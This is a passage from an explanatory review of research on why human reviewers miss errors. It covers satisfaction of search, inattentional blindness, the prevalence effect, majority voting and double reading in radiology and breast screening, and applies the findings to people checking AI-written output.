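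Adamo and colleagues propose that these effects have a common cause. In their theory, the first find becomes a mental template that takes up memory and steers attention towards similar things until it fades. They say the theory is largely untested. Early stopping, a bias towards similar things and the burden on memory could all contribute, probably to different degrees in different tasks.

### Attempts to reduce these misses

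Berbaum's team tested checklists as a remedy twice, once with radiologists reading the list silently and once with them saying it aloud. The context implies that neither version helped, although the sentence in which Adamo and colleagues report the results seems to be missing a "not". In an earlier experiment, radiologists who described what they were looking at while they read made fewer of these errors, perhaps because talking made them more deliberate.

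Pointing out suspicious areas hasn't worked well either. Software that marked possible abnormalities made no difference in one experiment. In another, injected dye made some abnormalities stand out, but radiologists missed more of the others, possibly because the bright areas drew their attention. A tool that highlights doubtful sentences in a document might likewise lead reviewers to miss more errors in the unmarked sentences.

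The most successful method so far is removing the first target, or repeating the search without it. A reviewer could try something similar by correcting the errors they have found and then reading a clean copy from the beginning. The evidence comes from people looking for letters on a screen, so this is reasonable to try but unproven.

Some of these misses may also depend on what reviewers think their job is. Sharma, Kota and colleagues (2022), in *Satisfaction of search (SOS) error and new lesions identification on imaging*, analysed scans of 1,655 patients in four cancer trials. Once radiologists had established that a patient's disease had progressed, they tended to leave further new lesions unmarked. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to satisfaction of search, but progression was the outcome the trials measured, so the radiologists may have seen the other lesions and not thought them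 worth recording.

### Missing a gorilla

In the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness, published by Simons and Chabris in 1999, people watched a video of two teams passing basketballs and counted the passes made by the players in white. A person in a gorilla suit walked into the scene, faced the camera, thumped their chest and walked off. About half of the viewers didn't notice.

What people notice depends partly on what they are attending to. In experiments with moving shapes, people who followed the black shapes were more likely to notice an unexpected dark grey one, and people who followed the white shapes were more likely to notice a light grey one. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), 29 percent of people missed an unexpected object when it was the same colour as the squares they were following, and 87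 percent missed it when it was the colour they were ignoring.

In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung scans and put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty didn't report it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that the radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices with the gorilla, and that eye tracking confirmed 12 of the 20 who missed it had looked straight at it. The gorilla was dark and the nodules were bright, so it looked quite different from what the radiologists were searching for. Because the sample was small, the result is consistent with a miss rate anywhere from about 64 to 93 percent.

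A gorilla has no medical significance, so this experiment alone doesn't show that radiologists miss things that matter. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 papers, some of which used more realistic objects.

| People tested | What they were doing | Unexpected object | Share who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 radiologists | Finding lung nodules in chest scans | Large breast mass | 66% |
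| The same 50 | The same | Swollen lymph nodes | 30% |
| 699 anaesthetists and trainees | Answering questions about surgical cases | Gorilla's head in a chest X-ray | 95% |
| 17 surgeons and trainees | Steering a camera through a model head | Loose screw, and an optic nerve out of place | 29% missed both |
| 15 surgeons and trainees | The same, with computer guidance on the image | The same | 93% missed both |
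| 34 surgeons and trainees | Watching a video of an operation | Swab at the edge of the picture | 53% |
| 39 surgeons and trainees | The same, while counting instrument movements | The same | 92% |

The most worrying result is that radiologists missed a breast mass that could have been cancer. They were looking for nodules inside the chest wall, and the mass was outside it. Their years of experience and the number of scans they read each week didn't predict who would notice it.

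The surgeons with computer guidance steered the camera more accurately than those without it but were far more likely to miss both problems. An aid can therefore improve performance on a task while making people less likely to notice anything else. Hults and colleagues, following the researchers who ran the video experiment, suggest that the guidance does this by giving people more to manage. When surgeons only watched a video, counting instrument movements affected what they noticed, but the guidance did not.

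Hults and colleagues warn that most of these experiments aren't strict tests of inattentional blindness. A strict test needs an object that people have no reason to expect, a main task that they can do without noticing it, and a direct question about whether they saw it. It must use only one unexpected object per person, because someone who has noticed one will start looking for others. Several of the experiments in the table used two. Radiologists also know they should report any serious problem, so a breast mass isn't completely unexpected to them.

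The distinction affects the choice of remedy. People who do well on tests of attention tend to be better at searching for things they know may be there, but a combined analysis of 74 samples found little sign that such tests predict who will notice something unexpected. Employers therefore can't select reviewers for this ability, and experience helps mainly when it changes what people expect. Hults and colleagues suggest adding a second reviewer with a different goal, who might be looking for what the first would overlook.

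A cue can have much the same effect. In an experiment that Taylor describes, radiologists looked at chest X-rays with a collarbone removed. Without a cue, about 40 percent noticed. When they were told that the purpose of the X-ray was to look for cancer that had spread, 83 percent did. The missing collarbone is an error of omission, and the cue gave the radiologists a reason to check the bones one by one. Hults and colleagues also describe 60 patients with known lesions on their brain or spinal scans. Radiologists reading the scans routinely missed the lesions in 21 patients (35 percent). Two radiologists who knew which kind of lesion to look for missed them in an average of 4.5 patients.

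### Whether people see more than they report

Researchers usually measure inattentional blindness by asking people whether they noticed anything unusual, and assume that everyone who answers no saw nothing. Nartker and colleagues tested that assumption in five experiments with about 25,000 people. In the simplest, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line also appeared at one side of the screen for a fifth of a second. When asked, 28.6 percent said they hadn't noticed anything unusual. Nartker and colleagues then told this group that there had been a line and asked which side it was on, and 63.6 percent chose correctly.

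If they had seen nothing, they would have been right about half the time. One simple interpretation is that about 27 percent knew the answer and the rest guessed, half of them correctly. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the share who chose correctly runs from 54 to 73 percent, so the share who knew could be anywhere from 8 to 46 percent. Nartker and colleagues prefer to think of awareness as a matter of degree, with many people having a little information and few having none.

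They also measured how readily people say that they noticed something. In one experiment, 71 percent of people shown an object crossing the screen for five seconds said they had noticed something, as did 7 percent of people shown no object. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2.0 and a criterion (c) of 0.45, so people leaned towards answering no. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, the miss rate would have fallen from 29 to 16 percent, and false alarms would have risen from 7 to 16 percent.

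Nobody corrects an error that a reviewer doesn't mention, even if the reviewer picked up some information about it, so the miss rates in these experiments still apply to people's reports. But the result adds a possible remedy. If some misses are doubts that people kept to themselves, it may help to ask reviewers to mark anything that seems odd, even if they can't say why.

Specific questions may also help. When the researchers asked the surgeons in the camera experiment whether they had noticed anything unusual, 4 of the 32 said yes. When they asked specifically about the screw and the optic nerve, 13 said they had noticed at least one of them. Some of those 13 may have just been agreeing with the question. The researchers couldn't rule this out because no surgeons saw a model without the screw. In Nartker's experiments, people who failed to notice something were often wrong about its colour,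 shape or position, so a question asked afterwards recovers only part of what they missed.

### Text and code

Most of this research uses images, and people take in documents differently. *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) tested inattentional blindness with written text. The researchers gave 90 doctors four radiology reports and 12 minutes to list any abnormalities and suggest what to do next. They had inserted a sentence that didn't belong in the middle of one report. For 44 of the doctors, it was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*: "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead." For the other 46, it was a normal result from an eye examination, in a report on a scan unrelated to the eyes.

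Of the doctors who got the television quotation, 75 percent marked or mentioned it, compared with 22 percent of those who got the eye examination. Faculty and trainees didn't differ significantly. The result fits the distinction between obvious and subtle errors, because the eye examination sounds like something a radiology report might contain. A language model that puts a plausible detail from the wrong context into a summary would make a similarly subtle error.

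More doctors probably noticed the stray sentence than the 22 percent who reported it. Kates and colleagues asked for abnormalities, and a normal eye examination isn't one, so a doctor who noticed it was out of place had little reason to write it down. They also never asked the doctors directly whether they had seen it. But someone trying to correct the report would have learned about the stray sentence from only 10 of the 46 doctors. Only one of the doctors who reported something odd wrote that they would contact the radiology department about it.

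The proofreading and peer review experiments give only indirect evidence on satisfaction of search in text. If finding one misspelling made readers more likely to miss the next, Ahr's students should have found a smaller share of the errors when there were more of them, but they found the smallest share when there were fewest. However, Ahr's errors were all misspellings, and the effect is weakest when the targets are alike. The *BMJ* reviewers, who looked for different kinds of error, reported only about three of the nine major ones. They may have stopped looking after finding a few, failed to recognise the others, or not bothered to list them.

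Something similar happens in code review. Braz's uninstructed reviewers who missed the password in the log mostly said they had been concentrating on something else. This sounds like inattentional blindness, but it doesn't meet the strict definition because finding flaws was part of their job. They also gave their explanations after learning what they had missed. Berbaum's design would separate the possible causes better. Researchers could give two groups the same code with one subtle bug, add an obvious bug to one group's copy, and compare how often each group finds the subtle one.

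## Why rare errors are missed more often

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Ahr's proofreading experiment suggested this pattern, and psychologists have since measured it more carefully with pictures. The effect matters for checking AI output because most of what a good model writes is correct.

### From one picture in two to one in a thousand

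Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures that looked somewhat like luggage X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. In a version that mixed common and rare kinds of target, miss rates ranged from 11 percent for the most common kind to 52 percent for the rarest.

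Much rarer targets are hard to test in a laboratory, because people would have to look at thousands of pictures to see a handful of them. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, instead used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-rays of bags for forbidden items. The data covered about 200 million trials, according to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of the items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, a group that included 30 of the 78 kinds of item.

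Detection in the game closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² of 0.92), so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. The players weren't professionals and had less practice recognising the rare items, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the gap.

The game's results also suggest that detection depends on how common each kind of target is, as well as how common targets are overall. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. About 0.5 percent show cancer, but fewer than 0.05 percent show architectural distortion, which is one of its signs. Similarly, one in 20 chatbot answers might contain an error, but only one in 500 might contain an invented quotation.

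### Wanting more evidence and giving up sooner

The leading explanation is that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before they call something a target (a stricter decision criterion) and give up sooner on each item.

A stricter criterion can be sensible when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of about 2 checks 1,000 answers, 10 of them wrong. With a hit rate of 84 percent and a false alarm rate of 16 percent, the reviewer would catch about 8 errors but also flag 158 correct answers. With a stricter criterion that lowers the hit rate to 50 percent and the false alarm rate to 2 percent, the reviewer would catch 5 errors and flag about 20 correct answers. The share of right decisions rises from 84 to 97.5 percent, but the miss rate also rises, from 16 to 50 percent. The stricter criterion therefore suits a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible,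 but it is a bad policy if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

The evidence for a change of criterion is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which about half of the items contained a target with searches in which 1 to 30 percent did. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity was 0.13 standard deviations lower, which was not statistically significant. The 1.80 figure is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that journals may not have published weaker results. Caruso and colleagues also couldn't get usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

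People miss fewer targets when targets are very common. In an experiment with simulated baggage, 12 people missed 15 percent of the weapons when half of the bags contained one, and 2 percent when 98 percent did, but their false alarm rate rose from 18 to 58 percent.

The shift depends largely on what people expect. Caruso and colleagues found that it was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find. Reviewers at work seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may exaggerate the effect.

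Without feedback, the effect can reverse in tasks where people sort items into categories with a blurred boundary. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people broadened a category as its members became rarer. A reviewer who judges whether AI answers are "misleading" without getting feedback might therefore start to object to milder cases as the bad ones disappear. But the usual effect can also occur without feedback. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) gave people no feedback but told them beforehand how common the targets would be. Miss rates still rose from 10 percent when half of the pictures had a target to 31 percent when 2 percent did.

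People also seem to stop searching sooner. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people responded 231 milliseconds faster on the pictures before a miss than on those before a hit. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage searches, reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare.

When Wolfe's group penalised fast responses, miss rates stayed relatively high, which suggests that people weren't simply stopping too soon. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes longer search times also failing to help in difficult tasks. As in factory inspection, extra time doesn't help someone who has seen the target and dismissed it.

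### Studies that found less

Fleck and Mitroff argued that many misses in these experiments are slips of the finger, which happen because people get used to pressing the key for "absent" and press it again before they can stop themselves. In their experiment, half of the 20 participants could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a target | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
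|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When people could correct their answers, the differences between the prevalence levels were no longer statistically significant. But each group had only ten people, and the miss rate still rose from 4 to 10 percent, so a smaller effect may have remained. People also took less than three seconds per picture on average, which makes slips likely. Chen and Howe report that letting people correct themselves didn't remove the effect in harder searches.

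The other well-known negative result comes from radiology. In a laboratory study published in 2003, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected disease. They measured accuracy as the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms for every possible criterion, so a change in criterion alone would not affect it. When they reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in criterion. The 2003 result is therefore consistent with radiologists missing more disease when it is rare.

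### Radiologists and baggage screeners at work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent, and none of the radiologists reported noticing anything unusual. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

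The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. The false positive rate was lower in the clinic, at 20 percent compared with 27, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

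A stricter criterion alone doesn't seem to explain why the miss rate rose from 12 to 30 percent. If the radiologists had kept their laboratory sensitivity and become just strict enough to cut false positives from 27 to 20 percent, they would have missed only about 17 percent. The rest of the rise must come from chance, lower sensitivity, or some other difference between a working clinic and a test. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence, which they couldn't avoid because radiologists would have noticed at once if half of their real patients had cancer.

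Airport screeners show the effect too. In one test, 125 newly trained US security officers found a larger share of the threats in simulated bags when half of the bags contained one than when 5 percent or fewer did. Horowitz's 2017 review, which combined 37 comparisons from 13 publications, concluded that the effect is robust and comes from a shift in criterion. Neither that review nor the larger one by Caruso and colleagues found that expertise reliably changed the effect.

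### Why a majority vote can make things worse

Having several people check each item and taking the majority answer can increase misses when errors are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which university students identified blasts, which they knew as cancerous cells, in images of white blood cells. The students knew in advance what share of the cells would be blasts. When that share was 10 percent, the average student missed 51.1 percent of the blasts. Epping and colleagues then picked seven students' answers at random for each image and took the majority answer, which raised the miss rate.

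To see why, suppose that each person misses a given blast with probability m, independently of the others. A majority of three misses it when all three do or when exactly two do:

P(majority misses) = m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

If m is 0.3, this comes to 0.216, so the majority does better than one person. If m is 0.7, it comes to 0.784, so the majority does worse.

| Each person's miss rate | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
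|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 13% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| 70% | 78% | 87% |

If most reviewers would miss an error, adding more reviewers makes a majority vote more likely to miss it too. The calculation is simplified, because some cells are much easier to recognise than others, and a vote will catch nearly all of the easy ones and miss nearly all of the hard ones. Even when the average miss rate is below 50 percent, a vote is more likely than a single reviewer to miss any particular error that most people miss.

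The problem comes from the majority rule. If the three people in the middle row worked independently and any one of them could flag a cell, together they would miss only 13 percent of the blasts, but they would also flag every cell that any of them flagged by mistake. In practice, people tend to miss the same things. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe's group in which two people searching the same images did no better than whichever of them missed fewer targets.

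Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. They had 290 users classify blood cells, of which 20 percent were blasts. A third of the images had known answers, and users got feedback on those images and were ranked by their answers to them. The researchers varied whether 20 or 50 percent of these feedback images were blasts, and whether users gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

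When blasts made up 20 percent of the feedback, individuals missed 35 to 40 percent of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10 to 15 percent of the other cells. Pooling nine people's yes-or-no answers cut the miss rate to 28 percent, as the formula predicts when the individual miss rate is below half. When blasts made up 50 percent of the feedback, people labelling the same cells missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms.

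Probabilities were more useful than yes-or-no answers. The researchers first used each user's results on the feedback images to correct that user's probabilities. This step alone raised the individual miss rate to 58 percent, probably because a person who gives honest odds will rarely go above 50 percent when only one cell in five is a blast. They then averaged nine people's corrected probabilities, but the averages were much too low. For example, about three-quarters of the cells with an average between 29 and 43 percent were blasts. When the researchers corrected the averages as well, the miss rate fell to about 9 percent, with false alarms at about 3 percent. The users had noticed something about most of the blasts, but that information was lost when only answers above 50 percent were counted.

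The correction requires items that resemble the real ones and have known answers. Such items are easier to get for blood cells than for AI-written reports.

### Rarity and long sessions

The prevalence effect is distinct from the decline of attention over a long session. Psychologists have mostly studied that decline with signals that come and go, which a watcher can miss through a brief lapse in attention. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening, by contrast, the image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on.

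Long sessions can't explain the results above. The radiologists missed fewer cancers in a three-hour sitting than when the same cases were spread over nine months. Half of Fleck and Mitroff's participants started with the rare targets and half finished with them, and the order made no systematic difference. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that time spent on a detection task can affect performance, but this effect doesn't depend on how common the targets are.

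People watching for events as they happen also miss a larger share when the events are rare. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* describes an experiment in which people watched simulated security cameras for two hours. They missed about 45 percent of threats when there were two and 25 percent when there were 25. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. The 45 percent is a rough figure because those sessions had only two threats each.

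Rarity may still cause some misses through lapses of attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on 60 people who searched for targets at 10 or 50 percent prevalence. But mind wandering should also reduce sensitivity. If someone finds 93 percent of targets while concentrating, but their mind wanders a quarter of the time and they then answer "absent", their detection rate falls to 70 percent with only slightly fewer false alarms. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable loss of sensitivity in their pooled results, so mind wandering is unlikely to be the main cause in most of these experiments.

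There is little evidence on breaks. US airport screeners work at the X-ray machine for at most 30 minutes at a time, but Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) wrote that it was unclear where this limit came from, and proposed ways to test it. On reading order, CREST reports that people's expectations build up slowly and depend more on long experience than on the last few items. This suggests that moving a few likely errors to the start of a session would have little effect on how someone reads the rest.

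### Remedies

Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing the effect, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback. People searched 1,000 bags, 2 percent of which contained a target, and at intervals got a block of 40 extra bags, half of which contained one. The blocks added 400 bags in total. People's miss rate on the rare targets was then no higher than on the frequent ones, but they raised more false alarms and their sensitivity stayed about the same.

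Chen and Howe report that bursts also improved sensitivity in one study of professional baggage screeners and another of specialists checking for cervical cancer. The effect wears off within a few dozen items, so they tried adding seeded targets throughout. In their experiments, two people normally viewed each image and a third settled disagreements. They replaced the second reader with extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent. People then searched longer before deciding that an image had no target, taking 22.8 seconds on average instead of 13.5. Hits and false alarms both seemed to rise, but the evidence for better sensitivity was weak, and Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

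Seeded items also have to resemble the errors that matter. In one experiment by Wolfe's group, a water bottle that appeared in 44 percent of the bags didn't help people find guns that appeared in 1 percent, although a common tool did help them find a rare tool. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) found much the same with letters. Adding known targets with feedback reduced misses, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among those targets. Seeding AI reports with wrong dates may therefore make reviewers better at finding wrong dates but little better at noticing a missing caveat.

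Incentives help to some extent. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found more of the rare targets when some targets earned larger rewards than others, but prevalence still had a stronger effect than reward. Feedback can also change how serious a miss seems. When Kunar and colleagues exaggerated people's feedback about their misses in a simulated mammogram search, the usual pattern reversed and people became too ready to report cancer. An employer couldn't honestly exaggerate feedback, but could tell reviewers about every real miss that is discovered.

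Sorting answers by how doubtful they look changes how common errors are in each group that reviewers check. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 50 errors, and a program puts the 100 most doubtful answers, including 40 of the errors, into a separate pile. Errors then make up 40 percent of that pile and about 1 percent of the rest. Suppose also that reviewers would miss 20 percent of the errors in the unsorted answers, 8 percent in the doubtful pile and 30 percent in the rest, which is roughly in line with the results of Wolfe and colleagues. They would miss about 6 errors after sorting instead of 10. These figures are illustrative, and the real gain could be smaller, because the 10 errors left among the other 900 answers are ones the program didn't flag, and reviewers who know that an answer has been cleared may be even less inclined to question it.

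## Second reading in radiology

The radiologists in the hospital experiment by Evans and colleagues missed 30 percent of the cancers that came through their clinic. L. Henry Garland, a California radiologist who began publishing on his profession's mistakes in 1949, had found the same miss rate for chest X-rays. *Radiologic errors, past, present and future* (Berlin, 2014) reports that the experienced radiologists he studied also reported disease on 2 percent of the X-rays that showed none and disagreed with their own earlier readings 20 percent of the time. A professor of radiology told Garland he hoped the research would stop because it was so bad for morale. Others assumed they would do better in their everyday work.

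Later findings are mostly consistent with Garland's. Berlin cites a 1976 study at the University of Missouri in which staff radiologists had a 30 percent error rate across several kinds of X-ray. In a 2010 study, three specialists reread 90 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. They disagreed with each other on 26 percent and with their own earlier readings on 32 percent. A disagreement isn't necessarily a miss, because a radiologist who changes their mind may have been wrong either time. Hindsight can also inflate the figures. A Yale report on mammograms that experienced radiologists had originally read as normal put the share of cancers overlooked at 15 to 63 percent, but a faint shadow is easier to see for someone who knows that the woman had cancer.

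In Health Imaging's *Error rates in radiology have not changed in 75 years*, the radiologist Michael Bruno argues that the rate has stayed the same because human eyes and brains have not changed. The task may also have become harder as the images have improved, since radiologists now look for much smaller abnormalities than Garland's colleagues could have seen.

### Thirty percent or four percent

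Bruno also says that good, well-rested radiologists make errors 3 to 4 percent of the time. Both figures can be right because they can have different denominators, as factory error rates can. In Garland's example, 10 of 100 X-rays show disease. A radiologist who misses three of the 10 and wrongly reports disease on two others has made errors on 5 percent of all the X-rays but missed 30 percent of those that show disease.

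Studies of everyday work calculate the error rate as a share of all readings. Berlin lists three such studies, with error rates between 3 and 4.4 percent, and Taylor reports discrepancies in 2.4 percent of more than 477,000 children's cases.

But the denominator probably doesn't explain the whole gap. At Garland's rates of 30 percent for misses and 2 percent for false alarms, the overall error rate would be 4 percent only if about 7 percent of images were abnormal. The real share is likely to be higher, because hospitals mostly scan people who are ill or injured. Everyday abnormalities also include many obvious ones, such as a badly broken leg, that researchers may leave out of a test. Studies of everyday work, like expert audits, usually don't count errors that the second reader misses too. The 4.4 percent, for example, is how often a team of quality-control radiologists disagreed with the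 original reports at six community hospitals.

### Ways of organising a second reading

In 1947, researchers compared four kinds of film for tuberculosis screening and found that results varied more between readers than between kinds of film. They recommended that at least two people read every film independently. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) describes how varied double reading has become since.

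The second radiologist may interpret the images without seeing the first report, or may read that report beforehand, as is common in hospitals. Radiologists who read an earlier report are more likely to repeat its mistakes, and Berlin calls this an alliterative error. A department may send every image for a second reading or only some. In a Norwegian survey, about a third of examinations received a second reading. The second reader may be a colleague with similar training or a specialist in that part of the body.

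When the two disagree, there are several ways to settle it:

- The department can act on any abnormality that either reader reports. This catches the most disease and raises the most false alarms.
- The two readers can discuss the case until they agree.
- A third reader can look at the specific disagreement and decide, which is called arbitration.
- A third reader can read the image without knowing what the dispute is about, and the majority wins.

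Hessel and colleagues tested several of these methods in 1978 with 100 chest X-rays and eight radiologists. The last method worked best, cutting errors by 37 percent.

### Second reading outside breast screening

Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies of second reading, excluding those that dealt only with screening, mammograms or trainees' reports. The share of cases with a significant discrepancy ranged from 0.4 to 22 percent. They didn't calculate an average because the studies defined a significant discrepancy in too many different ways.

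Most of the changes second readers made didn't affect the patient's treatment. In one study of 512 CT scans of injured patients, the second reader disagreed with 30 percent of the reports, but only 2.3 percent of patients received different care. In another, a second hospital reread the scans of 143 cancer patients and found major disagreements in 17 percent, which changed the treatment of 3 percent.

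Error rates vary greatly with the type of case. When two radiologists reread the scans of 105 patients with multiple injuries, they found that the first reading had missed 280 of 765 injuries, or 37 percent, although only 31 of the missed injuries were major. Specialists who reread 1,081 emergency head scans found four clinically significant errors. The highest rate among specialist rereadings, 22 percent, comes from a study of children's scans from other hospitals. That study, like most of those with specialists, judged the first reading against the second reader's opinion, which tends to inflate the error rate. But where a final diagnosis was available, the specialist had been more accurate in 90 percent of cases.

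Geijer and Geijer cite an estimate that the Norwegian departments spent 20 to 25 percent of their working hours on second reading. They suggest keeping it for high-risk types of examination, and think that having a specialist do the first reading may be a better use of the time. Letting radiologists choose which of their own cases need a second opinion also saves time. In two Norwegian studies of CT scans chosen this way, the second reading led to clinically important changes in 14 percent of abdominal scans and 9 percent of chest scans. These rates are high, but they don't measure how many errors remained in the scans that the first radiologist felt sure about.

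Several of the studies compared the detection rate of one reader with that of two. Radiologists call this rate "sensitivity", which is not the same as d′. The last column gives the detection rate two readers would have if their misses were independent.

| What they were looking for | One reader | Two readers | Two readers if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules on CT, 20 scans | 50% | 63% | 75% |
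| Lung nodules on CT, 9 patients | 64% | 79% | 87% |
| Lung cancer on chest X-rays | 33% | 46% | 55% |
| Bowel abnormalities on barium X-rays | 68% | 82% | 90% |
| Breast cancer on MRI scans | 80% | 91% | 96% |

The second reader helped every time, but supplied only about 50 to 70 percent of the gain that independent readers would have.

Some of that gain also came with more false alarms, which rose from 8 to 13 percent for the chest X-rays, from 4 to 9 percent for the barium X-rays of the bowel and from 12 to 19 percent for the MRI scans. d′ hardly changed for the chest X-rays (about 1.0) or the barium X-rays (about 2.2), and rose from about 2.0 to 2.2 for the MRI scans. So a single reader who was more willing to call images abnormal might have done nearly as well as the pair.

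In the chest X-ray study, the radiologists also read the images together and agreed on a report. Working this way, they found only 37 percent of the cancers, with no more false alarms than one reader working alone. As with software inspection, most of the extra detections came from people looking separately.

### Two readers in breast screening

Breast screening provides much better data, because programmes screen hundreds of thousands of women and can find out later who had cancer. Readers decide whether to recall each woman for more tests. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the European standard is two readers, with a third to settle disagreements, while the United States normally uses one.

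*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analyses a year of data from 33 English screening centres. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) followed women in the southern Netherlands, where the second reader did not know the first reader's opinion.

| | England | Southern Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 805,206 | 99,013 |
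| Cancers found by the first reader, per 1,000 women | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Extra cancers found by the second reader, per 1,000 women | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Women recalled by the first reader | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Women recalled by at least one reader | 6.2% | 3.6% |
| Women recalled in the end | 4.1% | 3.6% |

In both places, the second reader found about one more cancer for every 1,200 women. The extra cancers tended to be less dangerous. In England, 31 percent were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells haven't spread beyond the milk ducts, compared with 22 percent of the other cancers. The extra invasive cancers were also smaller on average. Finding a cancer early may save a woman's life, but Coolen and colleagues note that some of these small cancers might never have caused any harm.

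The difference in recalls comes from how the programmes settled disagreements. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall, so the second reader added 612 recalls, and 82 of those women had cancer. England used arbitration and recalled fewer women than the first reader alone would have. Arbitrators there passed the mammograms of about 17,000 women whom one or both readers wanted to recall. The English figures don't show how many of these women had cancer.

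An earlier Dutch study gives some idea of how many cancers can be missed when readers settle disagreements. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), two radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, read 106,093 mammograms before two radiologists did. The radiographers flagged 713 that the radiologists passed. Two radiologists then reviewed these, knowing what the radiographers had seen, and referred 122 of the women, 36 of whom had cancer. They did not refer 28 others who also had cancer, 20 of whom were diagnosed before the next screening. Referring every woman the radiographers flagged would have caught those 28 cancers but added about 560 false alarms.

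Disagreements between the two radiologists mattered less. Discussing these cases instead of referring every woman either radiologist flagged avoided 25 referrals but missed one cancer.

### Why the second reader adds so little

On average, a single radiologist in Duijm's study found 63.9 percent of the cancers, and two together found 68.6 percent. Two would have found 87 percent if their misses had been independent. One reason for the gap is that second radiologists could see the first one's opinion, though they tried not to look at it before deciding.

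Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, examined how seeing the first reader's opinion affected second readers, among 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman, second readers who could see this disagreed 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those who couldn't. When the first reader had passed a woman, seeing the opinion made no difference to how often the second reader recalled her. The first reader passes about 95 percent of women, so the second reader learns very little from seeing that a particular woman was passed.

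Cooper's results suggest that unblinded readers copy each other's false alarms more than each other's misses. Blinding had no clear effect on the number of cancers found. Centres with blind second readers recalled slightly fewer women, but so did their first readers, whom blinding can't have influenced, so the centres must have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch comparison, in a programme without arbitration, in which readers found 83 percent of cancers with blind second reading and 76 percent without.

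However, blinding doesn't make readers independent. In Coolen's study, the programme found 704 cancers and 162 more were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The first reader found 616 of these 866, or 71 percent. If the second reader had the same chance of finding each cancer, he would have found 71 percent of the 250 that the first reader missed. He found 82, or 33 percent.

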